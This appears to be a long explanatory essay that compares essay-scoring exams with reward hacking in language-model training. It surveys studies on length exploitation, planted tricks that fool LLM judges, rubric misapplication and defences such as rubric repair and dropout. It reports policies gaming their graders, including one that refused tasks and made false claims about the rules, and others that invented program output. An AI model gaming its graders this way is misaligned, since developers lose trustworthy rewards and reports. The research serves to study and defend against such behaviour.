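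The policy exploited this quickly. In a run with an earlier version of the network, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps because the policy had stopped reasoning. Accuracy on test problems fell by 17 percentage points over those 100 steps and by 32 points by step 230. Meanwhile, the network's average prediction went from 0.19 to 0.70 above the true success rate. With the later version, answers became 35% shorter in 87 steps.

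Li and colleagues tried to correct the score for length, much as a test maker might lower the weight on an essay's word count. They compared four strengths of correction:

| Strength of correction | Change in answer length | Best accuracy on AIME 2026 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Weak | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Medium | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Strong | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

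The policy started at 21.2% on these competition problems. With the strongest correction, it briefly did better than a policy trained on the known answers, which peaked at 25.0%. It then got worse, and by the end it restated its result an average of 68 times per answer. No strength of correction produced a large gain that lasted.

Correcting the score for length and then reducing it to pass or fail kept answer length within 13% of where it started for more than 300 steps. Once an answer passes, changing its length can't earn any more reward. With pass or fail but no length correction, answers still became 20% shorter in 100 steps.

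This matters when comparing graders because Echo-N1's reasoning grader also gave pass-or-fail rewards. The way a developer converts scores into rewards can give some protection against excessive length, whether or not the grader writes anything.

### How much of the hacking came from surface features

Liu's results on Arena-Hard allow one rough check of whether a policy wins mainly through answer length and formatting. The benchmark reports scores with and without "style control", a regression that tries to remove the effect of those features, so such a policy's score should fall sharply when the control is applied.

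| Policy and prompts | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on single scores, creative writing | 85.6% | 89.6% |
| Trained on single scores, hard prompts | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Trained on comparisons, creative writing | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Trained on comparisons, hard prompts | 97.2% | 86.2% |

The policy trained on comparisons scored 8 to 11 points lower, so length or formatting probably contributed to its success, but it kept most of its advantage. The policy that refused tasks and praised its refusals scored higher, which suggests that length and formatting had not been helping it.

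A reasoning judge might therefore resist padding and still be easy to fool. The refusing policy fooled its judge by making false claims about the rules and about its own answer. No experiment has yet isolated the effect of written reasoning on padding during training. Liu and colleagues had most of what they needed to do so, since their judges with and without reasoning came from the same models. Counting the words in their policies' answers would be an easy first step.

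## Which weaknesses get exploited, by test takers and by trained models

A grader can have a serious weakness that nobody exploits. E-rater gave high marks to BABEL essays, but no exam candidate writes them. Similarly, a test on fixed answers can show that an LLM judge accepts a lone "{" as the solution to a maths problem, but it can't show whether a policy will ever learn to write one.

### Exposure

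A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge then rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates by the number of answers in each training step, and call the result the trick's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

Their policy wrote 256 answers per step. If 1% of the answers use a trick and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 1.5 rewarded answers per step. At 2%, the exposure is about 3.1. In the main experiment, the policy never exploited a trick with an exposure below 1.92, so it probably wouldn't exploit this one at 1% but might well at 2%.

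Researchers can measure both how often a judge accepts a trick and how often the policy produces it before training. Lyu and colleagues gave each judge 14 tricks as answers to 471 maths problems and counted how many it accepted. The tricks included empty symbols, openers such as "Thought process:" and bare claims that the answer was correct. They also sampled 4,000 of the policy's answers on each set of problems to find out how often it produced each trick.

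Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers contained any of the tricks, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the tricks by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. Each trick thus reached the same judge at three different rates, which separates how often the policy produces a trick from how readily the judge accepts it.

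### Which tricks the policies exploited

The main experiment had 36 training runs with seven judges. Lyu and colleagues counted a trick as exploited if the share of test answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points and was still that high at the next check. This happened in 12 runs.

| Prediction made before training | Runs in which it named the first trick exploited |
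|---|---|
| Highest exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Highest acceptance by the judge | 6 of 12 |
| Most often produced by the policy | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first trick exploited was neither the one the judge accepted most nor the one the policy produced most. The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. But Lyu and colleagues also trained six policies from six new starting versions, with two planted tricks each. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one trick would be exploited first and one of the two rates predicted the other, and exposure predicted correctly all six times.

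Exposure has a smaller advantage over acceptance rate in predicting which tricks a policy will exploit at all. With the four main judges, an exploited trick had higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97% of comparisons, and a higher acceptance rate in 94%. A developer who can test only the judge would therefore still learn a lot about which tricks a policy will exploit.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. Policies exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three of its runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate model it was trained from in only one. R1-Distill-Verifier is told to explain its comparison step by step before giving a verdict, but this didn't protect it. No policy exploited xVerify, which gives a verdict of at most 16 tokens and no explanation. The two judges were trained differently, so comparing them isn't a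 fair test of written reasoning.

### Hard problems and later takeovers

Trained models exploited weaknesses only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even tricks with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread.

The way GRPO compares answers probably explains much of this. The judges that policies could fool accepted about 20% of all answers on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. If a judge accepts a trick with probability *a* and accepts answers in general with probability *q*, the average push that the trick receives is roughly:

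(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time, this gives (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.40, or 1.0, on hard problems. On easy problems, where honest work usually passes, it gives (0.60 − 0.64) / 0.48, or about −0.1, so training would slowly remove the trick. But the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

The same formula explains why one trick can replace another. In one run, the judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%, but the policy produced "{" almost four times as often. The policy began to exploit "{" at step 40. Once "{" filled most of the groups, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, and only something the judge accepted more often could still gain. At step 50 the policy began to exploit "Thought process:", which had replaced "{" by step 300.

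This happened in three of the four runs with such a pair. The tricks that took over had started with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, so a developer can't assume that an exposure below 1.92 is safe. Exposure predicts which trick a policy will exploit first, but which one eventually takes over depends more on which the judge accepts most, provided the policy still produces that trick occasionally.

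All of this evidence comes from one small policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems with whole-number answers. The judges could compare each answer with the correct one, which they couldn't do with an essay. The tricks were known in advance, and in the main experiment examples of them replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. The six later runs planted 3% to 3.8%, and exploitation began somewhat earlier than predicted.

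Policies also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect graders, describes an experiment in which 5 of 10 policies trained on maths against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed, mostly because they learned to submit empty answers. The experiment didn't test whether exposure would have predicted the exploitation.

### Why surface features are easy to find

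Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a grader's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. In one study they cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of maths questions at random, and the policy still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Because a policy can't learn to trigger random errors, a grader that is wrong much less often can do far more damage if it always makes the same mistake.

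*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by planting errors in a program that marked arithmetic. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and the policy's true accuracy levelled off at about 64%. Another accepted any answer containing "python", and accuracy fell below 1%. Each error also changed how the policy answered. It still worked through most of the sum when the word was "Certainly", but when the word was "python" it wrote some code and then invented the output.

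Across the many short phrases tested, whether a phrase spread depended on how common it was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. Rare phrases mostly died out if they accompanied wrong answers, but could spread if they accompanied correct ones, because training made those answers more common, along with the phrases in them. Exposure measured at the start of training would underestimate how common such phrases could become.

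The same thing seems to happen in open-ended tasks. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against an LLM judge that followed a rubric. In each run, they added a bonus for one feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. They used an odds ratio to compare how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

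| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Blessings | Not given | Never |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
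| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Particular format | Not given | Never |

Within each task, the more closely a feature correlated with good answers, the sooner the policy exploited it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two features it never exploited were too rare in those tasks. There are only six onsets of exploitation to compare, but they fit Egashira's results.

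Because proxy features accompany good work, a policy should find them sooner than arbitrary flaws. Length should be especially easy to find. A policy has to produce "{" by chance before training can reward it, but the answers in almost every group of eight already differ in length, so a judge's preference for length can affect training from the first step. No one has tested length with Lyu's method, which was designed for tricks that an answer either uses or doesn't.

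### Test takers compared with policies

No one has measured exposure for an essay exam either, so the idea applies to exams only by analogy. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 candidates sit an exam, 20% of them pad their essays, and padding earns a quarter of those a higher mark. That would produce 5,000 undeserved marks. BABEL prose would produce none, however readily e-rater accepts it, because it has no exposure. This is essentially Perelman's objection to ETS's BABEL detector. Padding and memorised phrases are more worrying because candidates already use them and some scorers reward them.

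A trick with high exposure still has to spread, and it spreads very differently among people:

| | Test taker | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | A few exams, plus practice essays | 76,800 graded answers in one small run |
| Feedback | One mark for the whole essay | A score for every answer, compared with seven others on the same problem |
| Cost of a failed attempt | An exam fee and perhaps a university place | One low score in a group of eight |
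| How a trick spreads | Coaching schools and online forums | Training changes the policy, and so all its later answers |

A candidate who gets a 5 instead of a 4 can't tell whether the extra paragraph, the long words or the argument raised the score. A coaching school can learn more by comparing many candidates, but it doesn't see eight scored answers to the same question. GRPO compares answers this way on every problem, so a policy can learn from an advantage too small for any student to notice.

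Effort also seems to affect how much people game. *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations*, a study of tutoring software, detected high levels of gaming in exercises where an attempt took little thought, such as choosing from a menu. Students who had scored lower on a pretest appeared to game more in these exercises, much as the policies turned to tricks on problems they couldn't solve. The study cautions that some of this apparent gaming may be honest trial and error.

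People can work out a trick nobody has yet produced, as Perelman's team did with BABEL, and exposure doesn't capture this advantage. A policy that can reason about its grader might do the same, and 4,000 samples taken before training could easily miss the trick. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that larger policies may find tricks outside their 14 types.

### Whether patches hold

A developer who knows about a trick can tell the grader to reject it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with a rule that blocked one trick. In two runs they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had exploited a different trick in the original runs and exploited it again. In the other two they blocked the trick that the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other, a delay of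 less than half an hour at the average speed of their runs.

Retraining the judge can work better. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned a judge on strings it had wrongly accepted. The average number of false acceptances during policy training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the policies collapsed as they had before. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Those strings matter only if a policy would write them, so the retraining could be good enough in practice. But the study tested only one combination of policy and judge, and Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried any defence of this kind during training.

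*Gaia2* (2026) reports another patch, which worked in its developers' experiments. An agent, a model that uses software to carry out tasks, had learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions until the LLM judge wrongly passed them. The developers added a general check on style, and the agent stopped exploiting the judge. The check may have worked because, unlike Lyu's rules, it didn't depend on the exact text of the exploit.

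Patching one exploit at a time is harder when a task has many weaknesses. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks for agents and found ways to cheat in 22% of them. On one task, an agent could cheat with a fake software package, a fake process or a fake program, and blocking one of these left the others open.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses one model to attack the checker and another to repair it, repeating this until the attacker finds nothing more or the budget runs out. The repair may still not last if a policy later trains against the checker. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, argues that training moves the policy towards cases the grader gets wrong, so a single correction stops working after the next round of training.

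### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A patch can also fix its target and make something else worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a scalar grader and subtracted points for every token in an answer. They trained four policies with no penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
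|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less often right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

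Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They argue that features such as length and confidence are correlated, so when a developer removes the reward for one, the policy shifts toward another. Here, a policy can shorten its answers by dropping hedges, and graders tend to reward answers that sound confident.

That explains the rise in confidence, but perhaps not the whole loss of accuracy. Shorter answers leave less room for reasoning, which could make the policy wrong more often even if the grader didn't favor confident answers. The penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, so we can't assume that reducing one bias increases every other.

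They also tested a published method for removing length bias from graders. Across five graders, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the graders now preferred shorter ones, and for three of them this preference was stronger than the original bias. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so training with one of these four graders would push a policy toward shorter answers despite the low pooled correlation.

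Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result, that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a bias has gone or moved. In their proof, the grader, the correction and the test answers stay the same and only the starting policy changes. Every test score is then identical, but training removes the bias with one policy and leads to bias substitution with another. To tell these outcomes apart, the developer has to train or select answers with the corrected grader and measure several features of the result. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that the bias had gone and not moved, though most may still have worked.

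### Flags and second readers

An essay scorer can have a similar problem. In the two-feature regression example, dropping length raises the weight on the content measure from 0.38 to 0.60. If that measure partly counts topic words, as e-rater's does, a candidate who scatters topic words through an essay gains over 50% more from doing so than before. The scorer's weights have changed rather than the writer's behavior, but the test maker has still traded one proxy feature for another.

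ETS's flags avoid this because they send suspicious essays to a person without changing the formula. But they have the same limitation as Lyu's rules, since a flag for repeated paragraphs doesn't catch padding that never repeats itself. Candidates also found ways around each update of Pearson's template detector, but slowly enough for Pearson to collect their new templates. A policy that switches to a new trick within 20 steps leaves a developer very little time to respond, unless the developer is monitoring the answers during training.

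Egashira and colleagues tried something closer to a second reader by replacing the flawed marking program with an accurate one at regular intervals during training. Using the accurate program every tenth step was enough to undo most of the harm from errors that had only held the policy back. For errors that had destroyed the policy's accuracy, they needed the accurate program every second step.

In most cases the policy kept using the trick, but it learned to combine it with correct work, which satisfied both programs.

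## One overall mark or separate criteria

A second checking program limits how much a trick can raise a grade. Another way to limit this is to divide the grade into separate criteria, so that excelling at one can't earn credit for the others. Examiners argued about whether this works long before AI developers began training models on checklists.

### Why large tests settled on one mark

In holistic scoring, a reader gives the whole essay a single mark, guided by descriptions of a typical essay at each level. In analytic scoring, the reader gives separate marks for qualities such as organization, vocabulary and grammar, and the examiner may then add them up. *Companion Studies of Rater Halo and Uniqueness of Analytic Scores* notes that holistic scoring is relatively quick, but that readers may disagree because they weight the qualities differently.

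Speed mattered a great deal in deciding whether to give essays one mark or several. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964) describes an exam for which about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay. In the following week, 145 readers marked the essays. Even with only one reading per essay, each reader had about 550 to get through, which left little time for several marks on each. According to ASCD's *A Guide to Standardized Writing Assessment*, holistic scoring became prominent in the 1970s, when large testing programmes were adding essays to their multiple-choice questions.

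Most of the essays in the Hewlett data came from exams scored with holistic rubrics. These rubrics listed several dimensions for readers to weigh, but readers recorded only one mark per essay, so an engine trained on those marks couldn't learn which dimensions accounted for them.

*Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008) summarizes the arguments for and against separate marks. A single mark can't show students what to work on, which matters most for people learning a second language, because their skills are often uneven. But separate marks require more readers and more training, and earlier studies had found them so closely correlated that they seemed redundant.

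### Whether separate marks add information

Lee and colleagues, who worked at ETS, collected six separate marks for 465 essays on each of two TOEFL topics. Two readers gave each mark. The reliability of their average ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 would be perfect consistency, so trained readers could clearly give dependable separate marks. It is less clear that the marks measured six different things. The table gives correlations for the first topic and then the second:

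| Mark | With essay length | With the holistic mark | With the holistic mark, after removing the effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| Organization | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.35, 0.24 |
| Vocabulary | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.44 |
| Sentence variety and construction | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.49, 0.48 |
| Grammar and usage | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.47, 0.55 |
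| Mechanics | 0.60, 0.67 | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.28 |
| Holistic mark | 0.89, 0.90 | | |

Essay length explains much of the overlap between criteria. The marks for development and vocabulary correlated at 0.85 on the first topic, but at only 0.35 after Lee and colleagues removed the effect of length. The essays varied widely in length, with a standard deviation about half the average, which strengthens every correlation with length. Even so, the separate marks for mechanics and grammar depended less on length than the overall mark did, while the mark for development depended on it almost as much.

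Separate marks can also overlap because of the halo effect, in which a reader's impression of one quality affects the marks for the others. A reader who admires an essay's vocabulary may also overrate its organization. *Companion Studies* compared readers who each marked one trait with readers who marked several traits on the same essays. Those who marked several showed signs of a halo effect, and the marks distinguished at most two underlying qualities.

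In the TOEFL study, most essays had different readers for development and organization than for the four language marks, so one reader's impression can't explain why development correlated so strongly with vocabulary. Halo should appear as shared errors, where a reader who is too generous on one mark is also too generous on another. The study's variance estimates imply that errors on sentence construction and grammar correlated at about 0.45 on the first topic and 0.37 on the second. For every other pair, the correlation was within about 0.11 of zero. The halo effect was therefore mostly confined to two similar criteria, and readers may simply have counted the same slip under both.

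The layout of a rubric may add to the problem. When the levels for different criteria line up in a grid, a reader can easily give the same level for every criterion. In *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) examined a rubric with this layout from a large writing test. They concluded that this common design casts doubt on whether the separate marks are valid, and proposed changing the structure.

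### Scoring each trait by machine

Software removes most of the extra work of giving separate marks. Yet researchers long focused on holistic marks, which give students little feedback, and are only now turning to separate traits, as Gaudeau (2025) notes in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*. The survey *Automated Essay Scoring: Recent Successes and Future Directions* reports that content traits are harder to score by machine than the essay as a whole.

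On the one Hewlett prompt with separate marks for each criterion, the typical engine did worse than a second human reader. The models in the Texas engine have since done better than a second reader on the mark for ideas.

Prompted language models are less consistent across traits. Strong open-weight models reach a kappa of about 0.6 on holistic marks, but they mark grammar and conventions more harshly than people do. This bias is stable, so an examiner could measure it on a sample of essays and adjust the marks. Short keyword lists generally work better than full rubric descriptions when these models mark several traits.

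### Rubrics as training rewards

A language model can at least attempt to apply any criterion that a developer can put into words, so developers can use a different rubric for every prompt. In a common version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion *k*, and g_k is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets it and 0 if not. Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns a fault's weight by avoiding it.

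Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug and gets two answers. One is short and sound, with instructions to blot the stain and dab it with cool water and a little mild soap, after testing a hidden corner first. The other is three times as long and recommends vinegar, dish soap and chlorine bleach, which destroys wool.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
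| Says to blot the stain, not rub it | 3 | Met | Met |
| Names at least three household cleaning products | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Says to test a hidden patch first | 2 | Met | Met |
| Suggests a professional cleaner if the stain remains | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Says to use cool water | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The long answer meets four of the five criteria, even though it would ruin the rug. The judge applied the criteria correctly, since bleach is a household cleaning product. The problem is the rubric, which has no criterion about harm to the wool. If the developer adds "recommends a product that damages wool" as a fault with a weight of 3, the short answer gets 10/13, or 0.77, and the long one gets 8/13, or 0.62.

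A judge can also misapply a good rubric. If an answer says only to "treat the stain gently" and the judge gives it credit for mentioning blotting, adding criteria won't help. The developer needs a more accurate judge or a criterion that is harder to misread.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to separate these two failures. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap 2024 model, or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold judge. Both judges were critique-based graders, because they had to write an explanation before deciding on each criterion.

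Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Since only the judges differed, any gap between the scores had to come from how they applied the criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria the policy had just begun to get credit for that all three stronger models rejected.

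| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the new credit from the weaker judge was therefore undeserved by the end. Two larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on the medical prompts. The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b finished at 0.316.

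The three stronger models can be wrong. gpt-oss-120b agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the three models did, at around 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect, so some of the credit the three models rejected may have been deserved. This is less of a worry for GPT-4o-mini, which agreed less with the experts and whose share of rejected credit kept rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and describe what had gone wrong in 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36% of them, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements, but the judge accepted it. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out. The remaining 29% were loose matches, mostly answers that were merely on the right topic. Essay scorers also gave undeserved credit for topic words. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many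 of these errors, but in almost the same proportions.

The halo effect doesn't seem to be the main cause. The judge marked all the criteria for an answer together, so a high mark on one could have raised the marks on others. But marking each criterion separately on a set of medical answers changed the judge's agreement with experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. These answers came from ordinary models, and a policy trained to score well with the judge might produce a stronger halo effect.

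A rubric judge may also reward something that no criterion mentions. Wang and colleagues simulated this with their bonuses for particular features. Each bonus added 0.5 to the rubric score, which is large given that they counted a rubric score above 0.5 as a success. But their finding about which features the policy exploits first didn't change when they varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.

The exploitation also reduced performance. Training on medical rubrics raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus for self-praise, but lowered it to 36.1 with one. Such damage may not show up on a general benchmark. After training on instruction-following rubrics, the self-praising policy scored much lower than the one trained without the bonus on a strict test of following instructions (23.7 against 33.3), but slightly higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark (10.5 against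 8.5).

Because Wang and colleagues had planted the biases, they could test whether a reader of the training logs would notice when exploitation began. They gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonuses. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what the trick was and narrowed down when it started. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the true start in five of six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Comparing answers over time probably helps because a steady rise in self-praise is hard to miss, even if any single self-praising answer looks odd but harmless.

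Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be detected without a second judge. They had the policy write answers when given the rubric, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. If training teaches the policy what the rubric requires, that gap should shrink. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where scores from the stronger models peaked, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

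### When the rubric leaves something out

To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy trained on medical prompts with gpt-oss-120b to the original model. When the three stronger models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they worked without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated both from 1 to 7:

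| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics help explain why, because 90.2% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

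Yes-or-no criteria also do little to discourage errors. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, and one is that the answer contains no false statements. The first false statement lowers the reward by at most a thirtieth. Further false statements don't lower it at all, and each extra paragraph might meet another criterion.

The second kind of judging, which Mahmoud and colleagues call "rubric-free", makes for a less neutral comparison than the name suggests. The judges still marked general qualities, including conciseness, before giving an overall mark. They were also instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalizes almost exactly the change that training had produced in the policy. A judge without this instruction might have preferred the original model less often.

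They also did not test whether more penalties would have prevented the problem. On HealthBench questions, where rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. They describe this as consistent with HealthBench's better balance, but the policy was the same one and had never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so the smaller drop must have come from the questions. A proper test would train one policy on the original rubrics and another on the same rubrics with more weight on avoiding faults.

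### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can look for missing criteria in advance, much as ETS invited people to fool e-rater. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search and distinguishes criteria that a rubric omits from criteria that are too vague. In one of its examples, the rubric only checks that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In another, the rubric requires a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what it should say, so a wrong definition passes.

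Their method, RubricArmor, repeats two steps for each prompt:

1. One model writes an answer that should get full marks despite a serious flaw. The usual judge confirms the full marks, and a separate judge confirms the flaw.
2. Another model revises the rubric. The revision counts only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.

The rubric revision process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. The final rubrics were barely longer than the first drafts. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

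On nine sets of answer pairs, a judge chose the better answer 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics, 70.1% with the first drafts and 74.0% with the best competing method. Most of the gain over the first drafts depended on having the attacking model write out the flawed answer. When it only described possible flaws, accuracy was 71.7%, perhaps because some of the flaws were imaginary and the repairs penalised good answers.

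Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor led on 13 of 15 comparisons. They point to its lead on scores that correct for length as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The corrections also show how much length still mattered. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, training raised the win rates of the three policies as follows:

| Policy | Gain | Gain after correcting for length |
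|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.1 points | 2.5 points |

At least half the gain disappeared for two of the three policies. GPT-4.1 also judged all these results, and the made-up refusals in Liu's experiments had fooled that model. To show that RubricArmor reduces hacking, researchers would need to track a gold judge's score throughout training.

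### Hiding some criteria at each step

A developer can also keep the same rubric but vary which of its criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

On average, this doesn't change which answers training favours, but it adds noise, especially for answers that rely on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by a point because of one criterion, and another leads by a point because of ten criteria worth a tenth of a point each. With half the criteria hidden, both lead by half a point on average. But the first answer's lead disappears in half the steps, while the second's typically varies by about 0.16 points either way. A stock heading that satisfies one criterion should therefore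 spread less reliably than a generally better answer.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge, with test questions and rubrics that differed from those in training. Without dropout, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. These are the average gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

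| Criteria hidden | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score that a policy reached on medical questions, and raised it by about two points in science. It mainly slowed the later decline. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden, so most of the decline remained. On medical questions, hiding 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none, probably because too few were left to cover what makes an answer good.

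Most settings had only one run, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half the criteria hidden. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% when no criteria were hidden. This three-point difference between identical set-ups is larger than any gain in the medical column above. The science gains of six to seven points are more convincing.

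Dropout works less well when two criteria reward the same thing. If each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time, and at least one still rewards the policy the rest of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and hid each group together. This raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across three policy sizes and both subjects. But the largest gain came from the medical setting where they ran each method twice, and in the other pair of runs, hiding groups scored about a point lower than hiding criteria individually.

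### Whether separate criteria leave less room for surface features

Separate criteria do make it pointless to pad an answer by repeating a point, because an answer can earn credit for each criterion only once. This fits the lower scores that Acuity's exam scorer gave to repeated answers.

Answers can still be padded with new material. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the more accurate judge, medical answers became 2.8 times as long and science answers 1.6 times as long, compared with 4.1 and 2.4 times with the weaker judge. When the policy's answers to a prompt got longer during training, they also tended to meet more of the criteria that reward including something (a correlation of 0.53), but no more of those that penalise faults. Empty words were no longer necessary for a higher score because extra claims raised it more.

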